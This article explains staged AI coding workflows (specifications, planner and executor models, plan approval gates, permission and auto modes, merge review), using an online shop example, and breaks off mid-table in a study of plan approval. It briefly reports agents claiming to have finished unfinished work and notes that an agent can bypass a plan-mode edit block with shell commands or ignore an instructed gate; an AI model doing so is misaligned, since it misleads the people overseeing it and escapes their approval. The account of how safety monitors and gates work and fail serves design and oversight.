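# Human review in multi-stage AI coding workflows: design, plan approval, separate execution and review of the diff

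## The stages of the workflow and the terms they use

In a multi-stage AI coding workflow, people and language models take turns working on a software change, and the work stops at set points until a person approves the next step. People decide what the change should do. A model drafts a plan, a person approves it, and a model (often a different one) writes the code. Automated checks and other models then look for faults, and a person decides whether the result becomes part of the program. Teams work this way because models can now write code much faster than anyone can read it, so teams have to choose what people should focus on.

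Most of the vocabulary is older than the models, and one small example covers nearly all of it.

### One change, from edit to merge

An online shop promises free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more. A customer whose order came to exactly 50 euros had to pay for shipping, and complained. The fault is one missing character, and the repair looks like this:

```diff
 def shipping_fee(total):
-    if total > 50:
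+    if total >= 50:
         return 0
```

A *diff* is the set of lines that a change adds, removes or alters, shown against the existing code. A minus sign marks a removed line, and a plus sign marks an added one. Unmarked lines are unchanged and help the reader find the place. For example, a diff might replace a line that charges nothing when the total is more than 50 with one that charges nothing when it is at least 50.

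The programmer normally works on a copy of the shop's shared code and submits the diff with a short description ("orders of exactly 50 euros should ship free, as the website promises"). The diff and description together are called a *pull request*, or PR. In *code review*, a colleague reads the PR and may comment on individual lines, and the programmer answers or revises. Once the colleague approves, someone can accept the change into the shared code, or *merge* it. Some companies use other terms. At Meta, the whole submission is called a "diff", and engineers "land" it rather than merge it.

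Meanwhile, a server builds the changed program and runs the tests, which are small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Programmers call this *continuous integration* (CI). A useful test here would check that an order of exactly 50 euros ships free. Google runs such checks before a change can go in, and a failure blocks the change unless the developer explicitly overrides it (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, *Modern Code Review*, 2018).

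Now suppose the page that prints invoices has its own copy of the shipping rule, still with the old `>`. The customer sees free shipping at the checkout and a shipping fee on the invoice. If no test covers invoices and the reviewer has never opened that file, the fault passes every check and reaches the merged code, where it is called an *escaped defect*. The team may undo the change with another change, called a *revert*. Researchers often count reverts as a sign of defects because reverts are easy to find in a project's history, but this is a rough measure, since people also revert sound changes and repair many faults without reverting anything.

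### What people wanted from code review

Code review began as a meeting. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), Michael Fagan described how teams of about four people at IBM, with fixed roles (moderator, designer, coder, tester), went through a design or a piece of code in sessions of at most two hours. They were there to find errors, not to fix them. Getting everyone into one room was slow, and most companies now use a lighter process in which one or two colleagues read the diff in a review tool when they have time.

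Code review at Google became very light. Across roughly nine million changes from 2014 to 2016, Sadowski and colleagues found medians of 24 lines per change, one reviewer, and under four hours for the whole review. Most changes drew no comment beyond the approval. Such a *silent approval* may mean that the change was fine or that the reviewer barely looked, and the record doesn't show which.

Finding defects is the most common reason programmers give for reviewing code. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% ranked it first. They also sorted 570 review comments by subject. Only 14% concerned defects, most of them small logic errors, while 29% concerned improvements to style and readability. Six comments, about 1%, raised a high-level defect.

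The number of comments doesn't measure the number of faults, and some teams will have argued out the design before anyone opened the review. But the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed had the same complaint, that reviewers remarked on formatting and missed problems with security or the structure of the data. Programmers also said that finding defects took more understanding of the change than any other purpose of review. At Google, teams disagreed about whether to discuss design in a review, and some wanted most of the design complete before the first review. So well before agents arrived, there was a case for moving design questions out of the review of the diff.

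Review had other purposes, which depended on somebody reading the code. All but one of the 17 Microsoft developers whom Bacchelli and Bird interviewed described it as a way to learn. Managers there used it to train "backup developers" for parts of a program that only one or two people knew, and to weaken the sense that code belonged only to its author. The early Google employee who introduced review told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was code that other developers could understand. Catching bugs was welcome but secondary, and review also made more than one person familiar with each part of the code. In the shop, that means a second person knows where the shipping rule is and can repair it while the programmer is on holiday, but when a model writes the diff, the reviewer may be the first person who knows.

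All this depended on code being faster to review than to write. The software engineer Addy Osmani points out in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that experienced engineers used to need less time to check a change than their junior colleagues needed to produce it, so teams could keep up with reviews without any special effort.

### Request in, code out

A *coding agent* is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it signals that the task is done. In the simplest workflow, a person types a request and the agent produces a diff.

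*The Workflow*, a guide to working with agents from the software company Software Mansion, divides the information available to a model into two parts. One is what it learned in training, which does not include a company's private code. The other is its *context*, the text available in the current session, including the request, the files it has opened and the output of the commands it has run. Context has a size limit, but instructions from early in a long session gradually lose influence well before the session reaches that limit. A new session starts without the previous session's context, so a programmer who mentions on Monday that the invoice page has its own copy of the shipping rule must mention it again in Tuesday's session, or write it in a file that the agent will read.

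A request to "make shipping free from 50 euros" leaves open whether exactly 50 counts, whether the threshold applies before or after a discount, and whether the agent should search for other copies of the rule. The agent will settle these questions, often without asking, and the person learns how only by reading what it did. That is easy when the diff is one line. Microsoft's *Plan Before You Build* (2026) describes a larger case, in which the agent has changed a dozen files before the user realizes that they had a different approach in mind: "The code isn't wrong… it just isn't what you were going for." Tests are little help there, since the code may well pass them all.

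Permission prompts do not solve this either, because a person can approve forty reasonable edits in a row that add up to the wrong design. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires approval for most edits and commands in its Manual mode, but many sessions no longer include these prompts. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code now normally starts in "auto mode" on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a second model reviews actions and blocks those that go beyond the request, touch unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to follow hostile instructions. This is a safety check on actions, and Anthropic warns against using it to replace review of sensitive operations. The person may not see any of the agent's choices until the diff is ready.

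### The staged workflow

The staged workflow moves those choices earlier, while they are still a page of text. People first agree on a *specification*, a statement of what the software should do and why. The *planner* is a model that turns the specification into a *plan*, an ordered list of the code changes and checks needed to meet it. The *executor* is the model that writes the code from the approved plan. A *reviewer agent* is a model that examines a plan or a diff and reports problems. An *approval gate* is a point where work stops until a person allows it to continue. There are usually three gates, at the design, the plan and the merge. The table follows the shipping rule through each stage, with the gates in bold.

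| Stage | Who acts | What it produces | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | People, often with a model that asks them questions | Specification: orders of 50 euros or more, after discounts, ship free | **A person decides** |
| Plan | The planner drafts, a person reads | Plan: correct the checkout, correct the invoice page, add a test at exactly 50 | **A person decides** |
| Execution | The executor | Diff | Whoever is watching can interrupt, but nobody has to watch |
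| Automated checks | CI | Test results | CI, where the team requires a pass before merging |
| Model review | Reviewer agents | List of suspected problems | Depends on the team: findings may block the merge or only inform the person |
| Merge | A person reads the diff and the findings | Merged code, or a request for changes | **A person decides** |

The case for stopping early is old. Fagan had teams inspect designs before anyone wrote code from them, because correcting an error early cost a tenth to a hundredth as much as correcting it in the last half of the process. Those figures come from large systems that people wrote by hand, and they do not carry over directly to agents, which can rewrite code quickly. Cursor's *Plan Mode*, the documentation for a feature of an AI code editor, advises users who dislike a result to discard the changes, make the plan more specific and run it again,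 since this is often faster than repairing the work. But a person still has to spend time reading a diff across a dozen files before rejecting it, and a missing line about the invoice page is much easier to notice in a plan with three items.

Each stage leaves a file because context does not carry over by itself. A guide on freeCodeCamp, a programming tutorial site, describes a framework that Anthropic published in 2026. In that framework, planning starts with `intent.md` (the request in the requester's own words), design turns that into `spec.md`, and the build stage writes `plan.md` before it produces the diff. Automated review adds its findings to the pull request. An executor in a fresh session can then work from the plan without the conversation that led to it, and a reviewer can compare the diff with these files instead of guessing what its author meant.

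Nobody recommends all of these stages for every change. *Plan Mode*, xAI's documentation for its coding agent, tells users to skip planning for renames, formatting and obvious bug fixes, and Cursor gives similar advice for quick or familiar jobs. The shipping fix looks like one of these jobs until somebody finds the second copy of the rule. Discoveries like this make it hard to decide in advance how much process a change needs.

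Tools can help enforce the merge gate. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode by default blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved and from approving its own pull requests. Teams can still choose not to require human approval, and a few projects no longer have humans review the code at all.

### From Reed's three files to plan modes

Programmers assembled this workflow by hand before vendors sold it. The programmer Harper Reed (2025) published an influential early description, *My LLM codegen workflow atm*, in February 2025. For a new project, Reed told a chat model to ask him one question at a time until his idea had become a detailed specification, which he saved as `spec.md`. He gave that file to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and had it break the job into small steps and write a prompt for each. He saved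 the prompts as `prompt_plan.md` and used a checklist, `todo.md`, to track progress between sessions. These steps took him perhaps 15 minutes. He then fed the prompts one by one to another tool, usually Claude or the coding agent Aider. For existing programs, he planned each task separately.

Reed's workflow includes design, planning and separate execution, with different models for planning and coding, but it mostly lacks a merge gate. If the code ran and the tests passed, he went on to the next prompt. He admitted that he still often found himself "over my skis", moving fast and suddenly lost, and he valued the plan partly because he could check against it. He also complained that the method was for one person, because agents working for several people collided and merging their work was horrific. Having a colleague read the diff came from the older tradition of team review.

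Within about a year, the planning step was a standard feature. ClaudeLog's *Claude Code Release Notes*, a third-party copy, lists improvements to Claude Code's plan mode by July 2025. GitHub (2025) added a plan mode to Copilot in JetBrains, Eclipse and Xcode that November, and GitHub (2026) added it to Copilot's command-line tool in January. The *Commit graph* for OpenAI's Codex has an entry by Ahmed Ibrahim, "enable plan mode", dated 1 February 2026. Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026) announced on 11 March that plan mode was on by default for all users of Google's Gemini CLI, with a stronger model doing the planning.

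These modes are very similar. The agent reads the code, asks the user questions, writes a plan and waits for approval before it edits anything. The tools differ in how strictly they enforce the wait. Gemini CLI removes the agent's tools for modifying any files except its own plans. Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves, except in sessions where the user has enabled the option to bypass all permission checks. Approving a plan in Claude Code can also switch the session into auto mode, and the user may then not be needed again until the merge. Many experienced users don't use plan mode. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) explains that he never really took it up because early versions kept interrupting him for approval, and he preferred to give the agent every permission and watch it work.

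By late 2026 models write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Claude Code was an early case. Osmani (2026) wrote in January, in *My LLM coding workflow going into 2026*, that Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code. The figures for the rest of the industry count people and reviews rather than lines of code. In April, OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) reported that more than 3 million developers used Codex each week. In June, Osmani cited GitHub's figure that more than one in five code reviews on its platform involve an agent. That figure includes agents that comment on human work, so it measures how common agents have become in pull requests and only loosely indicates how much code they write.

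## Agreeing on what to build before a plan is written

Before a model can plan a change, somebody has to decide what the change is for and how it should behave. Agents make this step easy to skip because they will produce working code from a one-line request. In a survey at Microsoft, 44% agreed that authors now discuss design less in advance, and 20% disagreed. When people skip the discussion, the agent decides the open questions, as it would have with the shipping rule. A practitioner quoted in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) said the agent is "making a decision even if I don't".

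### Seven decisions in one short request

Suppose the manager of the online shop writes "let users export their data". By reading the code, an agent can find out where the shop stores orders and whether it already has a function that writes spreadsheet files. The code doesn't contain the answers to these questions:

| Question | What the shop decides |
|---|---|
| What do customers want the export for? | Bookkeeping. Legal requests for a full copy of personal data still go to the support team |
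| Which data does it include? | Orders, invoices and delivery addresses, but no staff notes or fraud scores |
| Several employees share a company account. Who may export? | Only the account's owner |
| Does it include cancelled and refunded orders? | Yes, with a label, so that the totals match the customer's bank statements |
| How does the customer get the file? | By an emailed link that works for 24 hours and requires a login |
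| How long may a very large account wait? | Up to an hour |
| How will the shop know that it works? | A large customer's bookkeeper can import the file without editing it |

An agent could guess all seven, and the result would probably run. But "their data" could reasonably mean everything stored under the customer's name, including fraud scores, which the shop would then email to the customer. Tests written by the same agent might well check that the fraud scores are in the file, so they would not catch the mistake.

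### The interview

The usual way to get these answers is to have the model ask for them. Reed's early 2025 instruction to ask one question at a time is now standard advice. It saves work because an early answer can make later questions pointless. For example, once the shop has ruled out staff notes, nobody needs to discuss how to format them. Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends starting a larger feature with a very short description and having Claude interview the user about edge cases, the interface and trade-offs. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) adds that the model should start with questions whose answers would change the architecture.

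Interviews vary a lot in length. In VelvetShark's *Stop prompting Claude Code let it interview you*, the model starts from one sentence about a tool for saving bookmarks and asks what to do with stale links and duplicates. Such interviews can run to 40 questions or more. The `clarify` command in GitHub's Spec Kit, a free set of commands and templates for coding agents, asks far fewer. According to a copy of its instructions on SkillsMP, a directory of such files, the model checks the draft specification against categories including scope, data, failure handling and signs of completion. It marks each as clear, partial or missing, and prepares at most five questions. A guide hosted on Mintlify says the model ranks the questions by impact times uncertainty, recommends an answer to each, and saves every reply to `spec.md` before asking the next. The recommendations save time, but they also make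 it easy to accept all five defaults without thinking about them.

For existing software, the model should read the code before it asks questions. Tyler Burleigh has the agent write what it learns to a file called `RESEARCH.md`, corrects the file himself, and has a fresh session check it for mistakes. In the shop, this step might remind the manager that company accounts exist. Fred Hutch's *Agentic Git Flow*, from a computational biology group, adds a second chance to ask. One agent drafts a description of the change, and people edit it. The agent that picks up the work must then stop and raise any remaining questions before it writes code. Some teams also put a marker such as `[NEEDS CLARIFICATION]` at each open decision in the specification, so that nobody mistakes a guess for an answer.

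Explicit instructions to ask questions matter because models have been poor at noticing missing details. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removed details from the real programming issues in SWE-bench Verified. Models struggled to tell complete requests from incomplete ones. When they asked about the incomplete ones, their performance improved by up to 74% over runs without questions.

### What the specification should contain

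The specification for the export needs little more than the table. The purpose comes first because it helps settle small questions nobody thought to ask. For example, an agent with "bookkeeping" in its context has a reason to give tax its own column.

The next thing to agree on is the behaviour, in ordinary cases and edge cases, with numbers where possible. Claudino and colleagues studied the specifications in 114 open-source projects and drew 40 practices from the best of them. One project required query results within 5 seconds for networks of up to 500 devices, rather than just asking for fast queries. One team avoids the word "should" and writes "must", because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

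A line in the specification on what is out of scope, such as the legal requests, keeps the agent from adding things. The specification also needs any constraint that the code doesn't show, such as a contract, an industry rule or a promise to another team. It should state how someone will judge the result, preferably with a check that the agent can run itself. One practitioner described agents that stopped and said they had finished when they had not.

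People disagree about whether a specification should include implementation details. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners and examined 266 active public projects. Most of the tool makers they interviewed wanted implementation kept out of specifications, but about 78% of the specifications in those projects included some. Three quarters of those specifications named particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions. Such details go out of date whenever someone reorganizes the code, even if the software still behaves the same. Anthropic advises naming the files and interfaces involved, which is sensible for a specification that a team will use once and throw away. If the team means to keep the specification, file names are better left to the plan.

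### How much difference it makes

The best measurement so far comes from *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. A coding agent received an incomplete request and could question a second model, which played the client and had the complete requirements. A third model checked the client's replies. The agent then built the software with no further contact, and a task counted as a success only if the software passed every acceptance test. For two models, the researchers also ran the tasks with no questions allowed, and again with the complete requirements given at the start.

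| Model | No questions | After the interview | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The first column probably exaggerates the problem. The tests have to call the software in an agreed way, and agents had to learn some of those details from the client, so a sensible program could fail because it expected its input in a different form. The gap between the other two columns is more informative. Although the client was always available and knew everything, interviewing it provided only about half to two thirds of the benefit of having the complete requirements. The agents also sometimes misunderstood the client's answers. When quizzed afterwards, the nine models tested gave wrong answers on between 3% and 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. A person should therefore volunteer what they know that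 the model's questions don't cover, and read the resulting file.

Even with complete requirements, the models failed to solve a quarter or more of the tasks, which leaves many failures for the later checks to catch. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks after its interview.

Evidence from real projects is weaker. Claudino and colleagues scored each project's specifications and found that bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits (saved changes) in the top third and 20.4% in the bottom third. But the top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, against 3 in the bottom third, and larger teams may differ in many other ways. The researchers counted bug fixes by looking for commit messages that begin with words such as "fix", and projects vary in how they word these messages. A scan of the code itself found likely bugs at nearly the same rate in the top and bottom thirds (0.235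 and 0.248 per thousand lines), though the top third had about half as many suspected vulnerabilities.

Longer instructions don't necessarily help. The review *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) cites a study of the standing instruction files that agents read. In that study, unnecessary requirements lowered task success and increased the use of tokens, the units of text that models process and vendors charge for.

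### Spec-driven development

*Spec-driven development* means writing the specification first and having agents work from it. The practice spread quickly. Agarwal and colleagues found specification files in 73,030 public GitHub projects, almost all from 2025 or later, although one app generator accounts for 13,749 of those projects.

Delimarsky (2025), in *Diving Into Spec-Driven Development With GitHub Spec Kit*, argues that if a team doesn't decide what it is building and why, the code becomes the specification by default, and code is a poor place to negotiate requirements. Spec Kit starts with a "constitution" of principles for the whole project, then takes the user through a specification, a plan and a list of tasks. Amazon's Kiro, a coding tool built around the same idea, produces three files, one each for requirements, design and tasks. According to Kiro's *Concepts*, the first, `requirements.md`,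 uses EARS notation, a set of sentence patterns along the lines of "when a customer requests an export, the shop shall email a link". Kiro's *Specs* also describes a Quick Spec option for familiar features, which saves time by generating all three files without approval gates, so nobody agrees to the requirements before the design and tasks are written.

Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, distinguishes three degrees of the practice, and Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, uses the same ones:

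- **Spec-first:** the specification guides one piece of work. The shop can delete it once the export is live.
- **Spec-anchored:** the team keeps it. Someone who adds gift cards to the export next year updates the specification too.
- **Spec-as-source:** people edit only the specification, and a model regenerates the code.

Few tools attempt the third, spec-as-source. Böckeler tried an early version of Tessl's tool, which put a "do not edit" notice at the top of each generated file. Generating code several times from the same specification gave different results, so she kept making the specification more precise to get the same code twice. This reminded her of model-driven development, an older approach in which programmers wrote formal models and a generator turned them into code. It never caught on for business software because it was too rigid, and she worried that spec-as-source could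 be both rigid and unpredictable.

### Documents nobody reads

Models write specifications so easily that the documents get long. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit gave her so many repetitive files that she would rather have reviewed code. The agent also didn't reliably follow the specifications. It mistook notes describing existing classes for instructions to create new ones, and generated them all again. She tested these tools in September 2025, and both the tools and the models have changed a great deal since.

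However, most of the tool users whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed between May and September 2026 still read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. In the public projects, bots wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on specifications, though people may have discussed the specifications elsewhere.

A long document can also exist without anyone having decided much. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined student projects in which agents wrote most of the specifications. The specifications committed by agents were more than three times as long as those with no declared agent, and 91% of them included acceptance criteria, compared with 73% of the others. One of the prompts used to produce the agents' specifications was "you can write the spec".

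A mismatch between specification and code can also arise in two ways. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, the specification requires a session to expire after 30 minutes. If the agent makes it 60 minutes, the code has drifted from the specification. If the team later chooses 60 but doesn't update the specification, the specification has decayed. A test can reveal the mismatch, but a person still has to work out which number is right.

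One team on Reddit reported that spec-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long. The team said that after months it still couldn't prove the code was better.

### When to build a prototype first

Another objection is that people often don't know what they want until they see it. This objection is stronger now that agents can make a rough version in minutes. Anthropic suggests asking for four very different designs of a dashboard, or for a mock-up of a toolbar with fake data, before connecting anything to the real program. The Upwork conversations also support the objection. Where clients added requirements after the first request, Li and colleagues found that on average 69% of those requirements came out in the first quarter of the conversation. The other 31% came later, and an early interview might not have found them.

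Supporters of specifications reply that it is unfair to compare them with "waterfall" projects, in which teams spent months on requirements before anyone wrote code. Osmani borrows the phrase "waterfall in 15 minutes" for the new version, and a team that has lost 15 minutes can easily start again. This is a good answer to the objection that specifications take too long to write, but people still need time to read them. The document therefore has to be short, and people have to read at least the purpose, the important decisions and the acceptance criteria. A team that won't maintain its specifications can delete them after the merge, so that no later agent follows an outdated one.

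Agarwal and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that much of the benefit may come from the person having to work out their goals, whatever the agent then does with the file. If this is right, the interview is worth doing even when the document is used for only a day, and having an agent write the specification from a five-word prompt loses much of the benefit.

Small changes need neither a prototype nor a specification, and Anthropic counts a change as small if the user could describe the diff in one sentence. For larger work, a prototype should come first when the open questions concern appearance or convenience, or when nobody knows whether an approach will work. The team can then discard the code and write down what it learned. The specification should come first when a mistake would be hard to see or hard to undo. The shop can mock up the export page with invented orders and let a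 few customers try it. But it should settle who may download a company's records before the page uses real ones, because a prototype with invented orders will look fine even if the wrong people have access.

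## Drafting, checking and approving the plan

The specification for the data export defines what customers will get, but not which files have to change or in what order. The shop's code also may not work the way the manager remembers. Before anyone edits anything, the planner has to find out how the code works and which changes to make in what order. Then a person has to decide whether the plan is good enough to build from.

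### How the planner works

The planner starts by exploring the code. OpenAI's *plan prompt (#9975)* contains the instructions for Codex's plan mode as of January 2026. It requires the planner to look up facts itself, such as where the shop stores refunds, and to ask the user about preferences, offering two to four options and a recommended default. If the user doesn't answer, the planner uses the default and records it in the plan as an assumption. The assumptions are worth reading first because some are decisions that no person has made.

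The planner may also run tests and trial builds, even if these leave temporary files behind, but it may not change the project's own files. If a test fails after the change, the earlier run shows whether it was already failing.

The planner then names the files to change and lists the steps in order, with a check for each. *Agent Plans and the Task Artifact Gap* (2026) summarizes a study of 85 plan files on GitHub, which likewise consisted mainly of implementation steps, file locations and validation. Most of the files appeared in only one commit, so teams seem to write a plan for one job and not revise it afterwards.

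Vendors give their planners different instructions about detail. OpenAI wanted exact file paths, function names and test commands, so that whoever writes the code has no decisions left to make. Claude Code's instructions, which Ronacher quoted in December 2025, were to write a plan "concise enough to scan quickly" that covers only the recommended approach. A plan that lists every function leaves less to guess but is nearly as slow to read as the code. A short plan is easier to check, but the reader has to ask about any alternatives the planner rejected.

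Once the plan is ready, the planner stops. Anthropic, Cursor, GitHub and Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* describe similar choices for the person at this point, and Codex works in much the same way:

| Tool | How the person changes the plan | What starts the coding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Edits it in a text editor, or tells Claude what to change | Choosing "yes", with or without a prompt for each later edit |
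| Codex | Answers the planner's questions in the chat | Leaving plan mode. An order typed in the chat is not enough |
| Cursor | Edits it in the chat or as a file | Clicking to build |
| GitHub Copilot | Answers open questions and asks for revisions | Clicking "Start Implementation" |
| Jules (Google's coding agent) | Expands the steps and comments in the chat | Clicking to approve, or a timer running out |

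Cursor saves plans in the user's home directory by default, so colleagues can't see a plan until the user moves it into the project. Anthropic's lesson for engineering teams, *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, recommends committing the approved plan with the code.

### A plan with two faults

The following plan for the shop's export contains two faults. A careful reader can find one by comparing the plan with the specification, but needs the code to find the other.

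```markdown
# Plan: customer data export (from spec.md)

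## Files that change
exports/build.py (new), exports/routes.py (new),
account/page.html, tests/test_export.py (new)

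## Order of work
1. Build the spreadsheet: orders, invoices, delivery addresses.
   Get the orders from list_orders(account), which the
   "My orders" page already uses. Add a status column to
   label cancelled and refunded orders.
   Check: an account with three orders gives three rows.
2. Add the export request, open to any logged-in user
   of the account.
   Check: a logged-out visitor gets an error.
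3. Build the file in the background. Email a link that
   requires a login and stops working after 24 hours.
   Check: the link fails after 25 hours.
4. Add the button to the account page.
   Check: screenshot.

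## Risks
Very large accounts may take several minutes.

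## Not included
Staff notes, fraud scores, legal requests for personal data.
```

Anthropic advises engineers to ask what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which options Claude decided against. They should keep revising until an engineer who never saw the conversation could build the change from the plan alone. Plannotator's *How to Approve AI Coding Plans Before Execution*, the documentation for an open-source review tool, recommends approving a plan only if it covers the outcome, the boundaries, the important choices, the risks and the validation. Applied to the export, a checklist along these lines gives the following answers:

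| Question | The export plan |
|---|---|
| Does every decision in the specification appear unchanged? | No. Step 2 lets any user of the account export, but the specification allows only the owner |
| Does the plan add anything that nobody asked for? | No |
| What has the planner assumed? | The plan lists no assumptions, so the person should ask |
| Do the functions it reuses do what the step needs? | Impossible to tell from the plan. Somebody has to open `list_orders` |
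| Would each check fail if the executor got the step wrong? | Not in steps 1 and 2 |
| What could go badly wrong? | The wrong employee could download the company's records. The plan mentions only slow exports |
| Which approaches did the planner reject? | The plan gives only the recommended one |
| Could a stranger to the conversation build it? | Mostly, but the spreadsheet's column names are missing |

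The fault in step 2 is visible but easy to miss, because "any logged-in user of the account" sounds secure. The step's check would still pass, because it only tests access by a visitor who hasn't logged in.

The other fault is in step 1, which reuses `list_orders`. That function leaves out cancelled orders because the "My orders" page doesn't show them. The export will have the planned status column, but no rows marked "cancelled". Its totals won't match the customer's bank statements, and the bookkeeper may be the first to notice. The step looks sound in the plan because reusing an existing function is usually good practice.

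A reviewer who has never opened the code can still expose this fault by asking for a better check. If the test account in step 1 includes a cancelled order, the test will fail when the executor runs it. So it is worth reading the checks as closely as the steps and asking which mistakes each one would miss.

Anthropic suggests that the engineer approve routine plans and a tech lead or architect approve riskier ones. The plan for the export is probably one of the riskier ones, because the export gives out a company's records.

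### Blocking the agent or asking it to wait

The agent must not change the code while the person reads the plan. Some tools enforce this by withholding write access, and others rely on an instruction to the agent.

GitHub Copilot enforces the limit on editing during planning by restricting the tools its Plan agent has in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. According to Classmethod's *計画→実行のVS Code Planエージェント。カスタムエージェントの参照実装としても使えます*, a Japanese guide to the agent's definition, the agent has tools for searching the project but none for editing it. The definition also tells the agent never to consider implementing anything, though it would have trouble doing so without an editing tool. In Codex's read-only mode, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system (macOS or Linux) restricts what the agent's commands can touch, and Codex needs the user's approval to edit a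 file or run a command.

Plan mode and read-only mode are separate settings in Codex. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* lists `/plan` for the first and `/permissions` for the second. The January prompt expressed plan mode's limits as instructions to the model, so a user who wants the operating system to enforce those limits should also switch to read-only mode.

An instructed gate can be a single sentence in the request, such as "Wait for my approval before implementing." Some teams put a standing rule in the project's instruction file that the agent may not write code until somebody types "approved". Instructions like these work in any tool and take a minute to set up. However, Microsoft's *Plan work with agents in VS Code* warns that such a request guides the agent's behaviour but does not change the session's permissions. An agent that ignores or misreads the instruction can therefore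 still start writing code.

An agent can easily misread whether the user has approved a plan. "Looks good, but what about refunds?" could be an approval followed by a question, or a request to keep planning. A ticket that the agent opens might contain the word "approved" for an unrelated reason. OpenAI tried to prevent one kind of misreading by telling the Codex planner that neither a user's tone nor a direct order ends plan mode. If the user says "go ahead and build it", the planner is supposed to plan the implementation.

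The instruction can also be lost when a long session fills the context and Claude Code summarizes older messages to make room. Anthropic warns that the summary may drop a boundary such as "wait until I review before deploying". In auto mode, a second model checks actions and would normally enforce that boundary, but it relies on rereading the conversation, so it can't enforce a boundary the summary has dropped. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, a setting that blocks a chosen action in every mode.

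Users can't always tell which kind of gate they have. Ronacher expected Claude Code's plan mode to make the editing tools read-only, but he found them still available, with only "a rather short predefined prompt" to keep the agent from editing. Claude Code's block on edits doesn't apply in sessions that can bypass permissions, which Ronacher usually uses. He may have been looking at that exception, or Anthropic may have changed the tool since.

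An agent without an editing tool can also get around an enforced gate by changing files with a shell command. Microsoft prevents this by giving Copilot's Plan agent no terminal commands, but then the planner can't run the tests. Claude Code's planner can run commands, and where auto mode is available, the second model allows or blocks them. This is more useful for planning, but it depends on that model's judgement.

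Sometimes a plan is approved although nobody has read it. In Jules, if the user navigates away, a timer eventually approves the plan, which Google presents as a convenience ("no need to babysit"). Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second agent that criticizes and refines plans that don't require human intervention. Google reports that this reduced task failures by 9.5%, which is a good reason to have a model check plans that nobody would otherwise check. But the figure doesn't compare the critic with a human reviewer, and a critic given only the request can't determine who the shop wants to have access to exports.

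Clicking "approve" without reading the plan has the same weakness as the timer. Approval also covers only the plan as it stood at that moment. Plannotator advises treating any later change as a new proposal that needs its own decision, and its tool shows the differences between versions so that the person doesn't have to reread everything. Approval doesn't guarantee that the executor will follow the plan.

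### Approving once or approving every action

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the person also approves most actions one by one. This has an advantage over approving a plan, because the person sees what the agent is about to do rather than a prediction of it. But in step 1 of the export, the prompt would show only a call to `list_orders`, which looks reasonable.

The larger problem is the number of prompts. Nearly all of them are for harmless actions, and people who have accepted fifty in a row tend not to read the next one carefully. Anthropic recommends auto mode for "reducing prompt fatigue", and Claude Code now makes it very easy to switch, since a request to run a shell command can include the option to approve it and put the whole session in auto mode.

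Vendors have replaced many approval prompts with restricted environments and models that judge the remaining requests. By default, Codex can edit files and run commands inside a version-controlled project without asking, but it needs the user's approval to work outside the project folder or use the network. Users can send those requests to a reviewer agent instead, which checks for data theft, attempts to find passwords, lasting damage to security and destructive actions. If the review fails for technical reasons, the action doesn't run. Claude Code's auto mode resumes prompting the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total.

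Because these checks are designed for safety, they miss mistakes in ordinary code. In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent edit most files in the working directory without a review by the second model. Codex likewise adds no review to actions that stay inside its sandbox, the restricted environment it runs in. So neither tool's check will catch an executor that leaves the cancelled orders out of the export.

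Anthropic describes the change as a shift from reviewing actions to reviewing artifacts, meaning the plan and the finished work. This seems sensible, since a person can think properly about one plan but not about two hundred prompts. But it makes the plan review more important, because the next person to look at the substance of the change may be the one reading the diff. Prompts are still useful for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing code or changing a live database, and people are more likely to read them when they are rare. Claude Code's "ask" rules force these prompts even in auto mode.

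### Whether people notice a faulty plan

Having people approve plans assumes that they can recognize a bad one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this assumption with 248 online workers and an AI assistant that ran on GPT-3.5. In a simulation, the assistant planned six everyday tasks and then carried them out step by step. Three of the six plans were flawed.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group could edit the plans, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could only watch. Everyone had to say whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. The answers of the 63 people who could only watch are the easiest to interpret, because they all judged the same unedited plans:

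| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Assistant got it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

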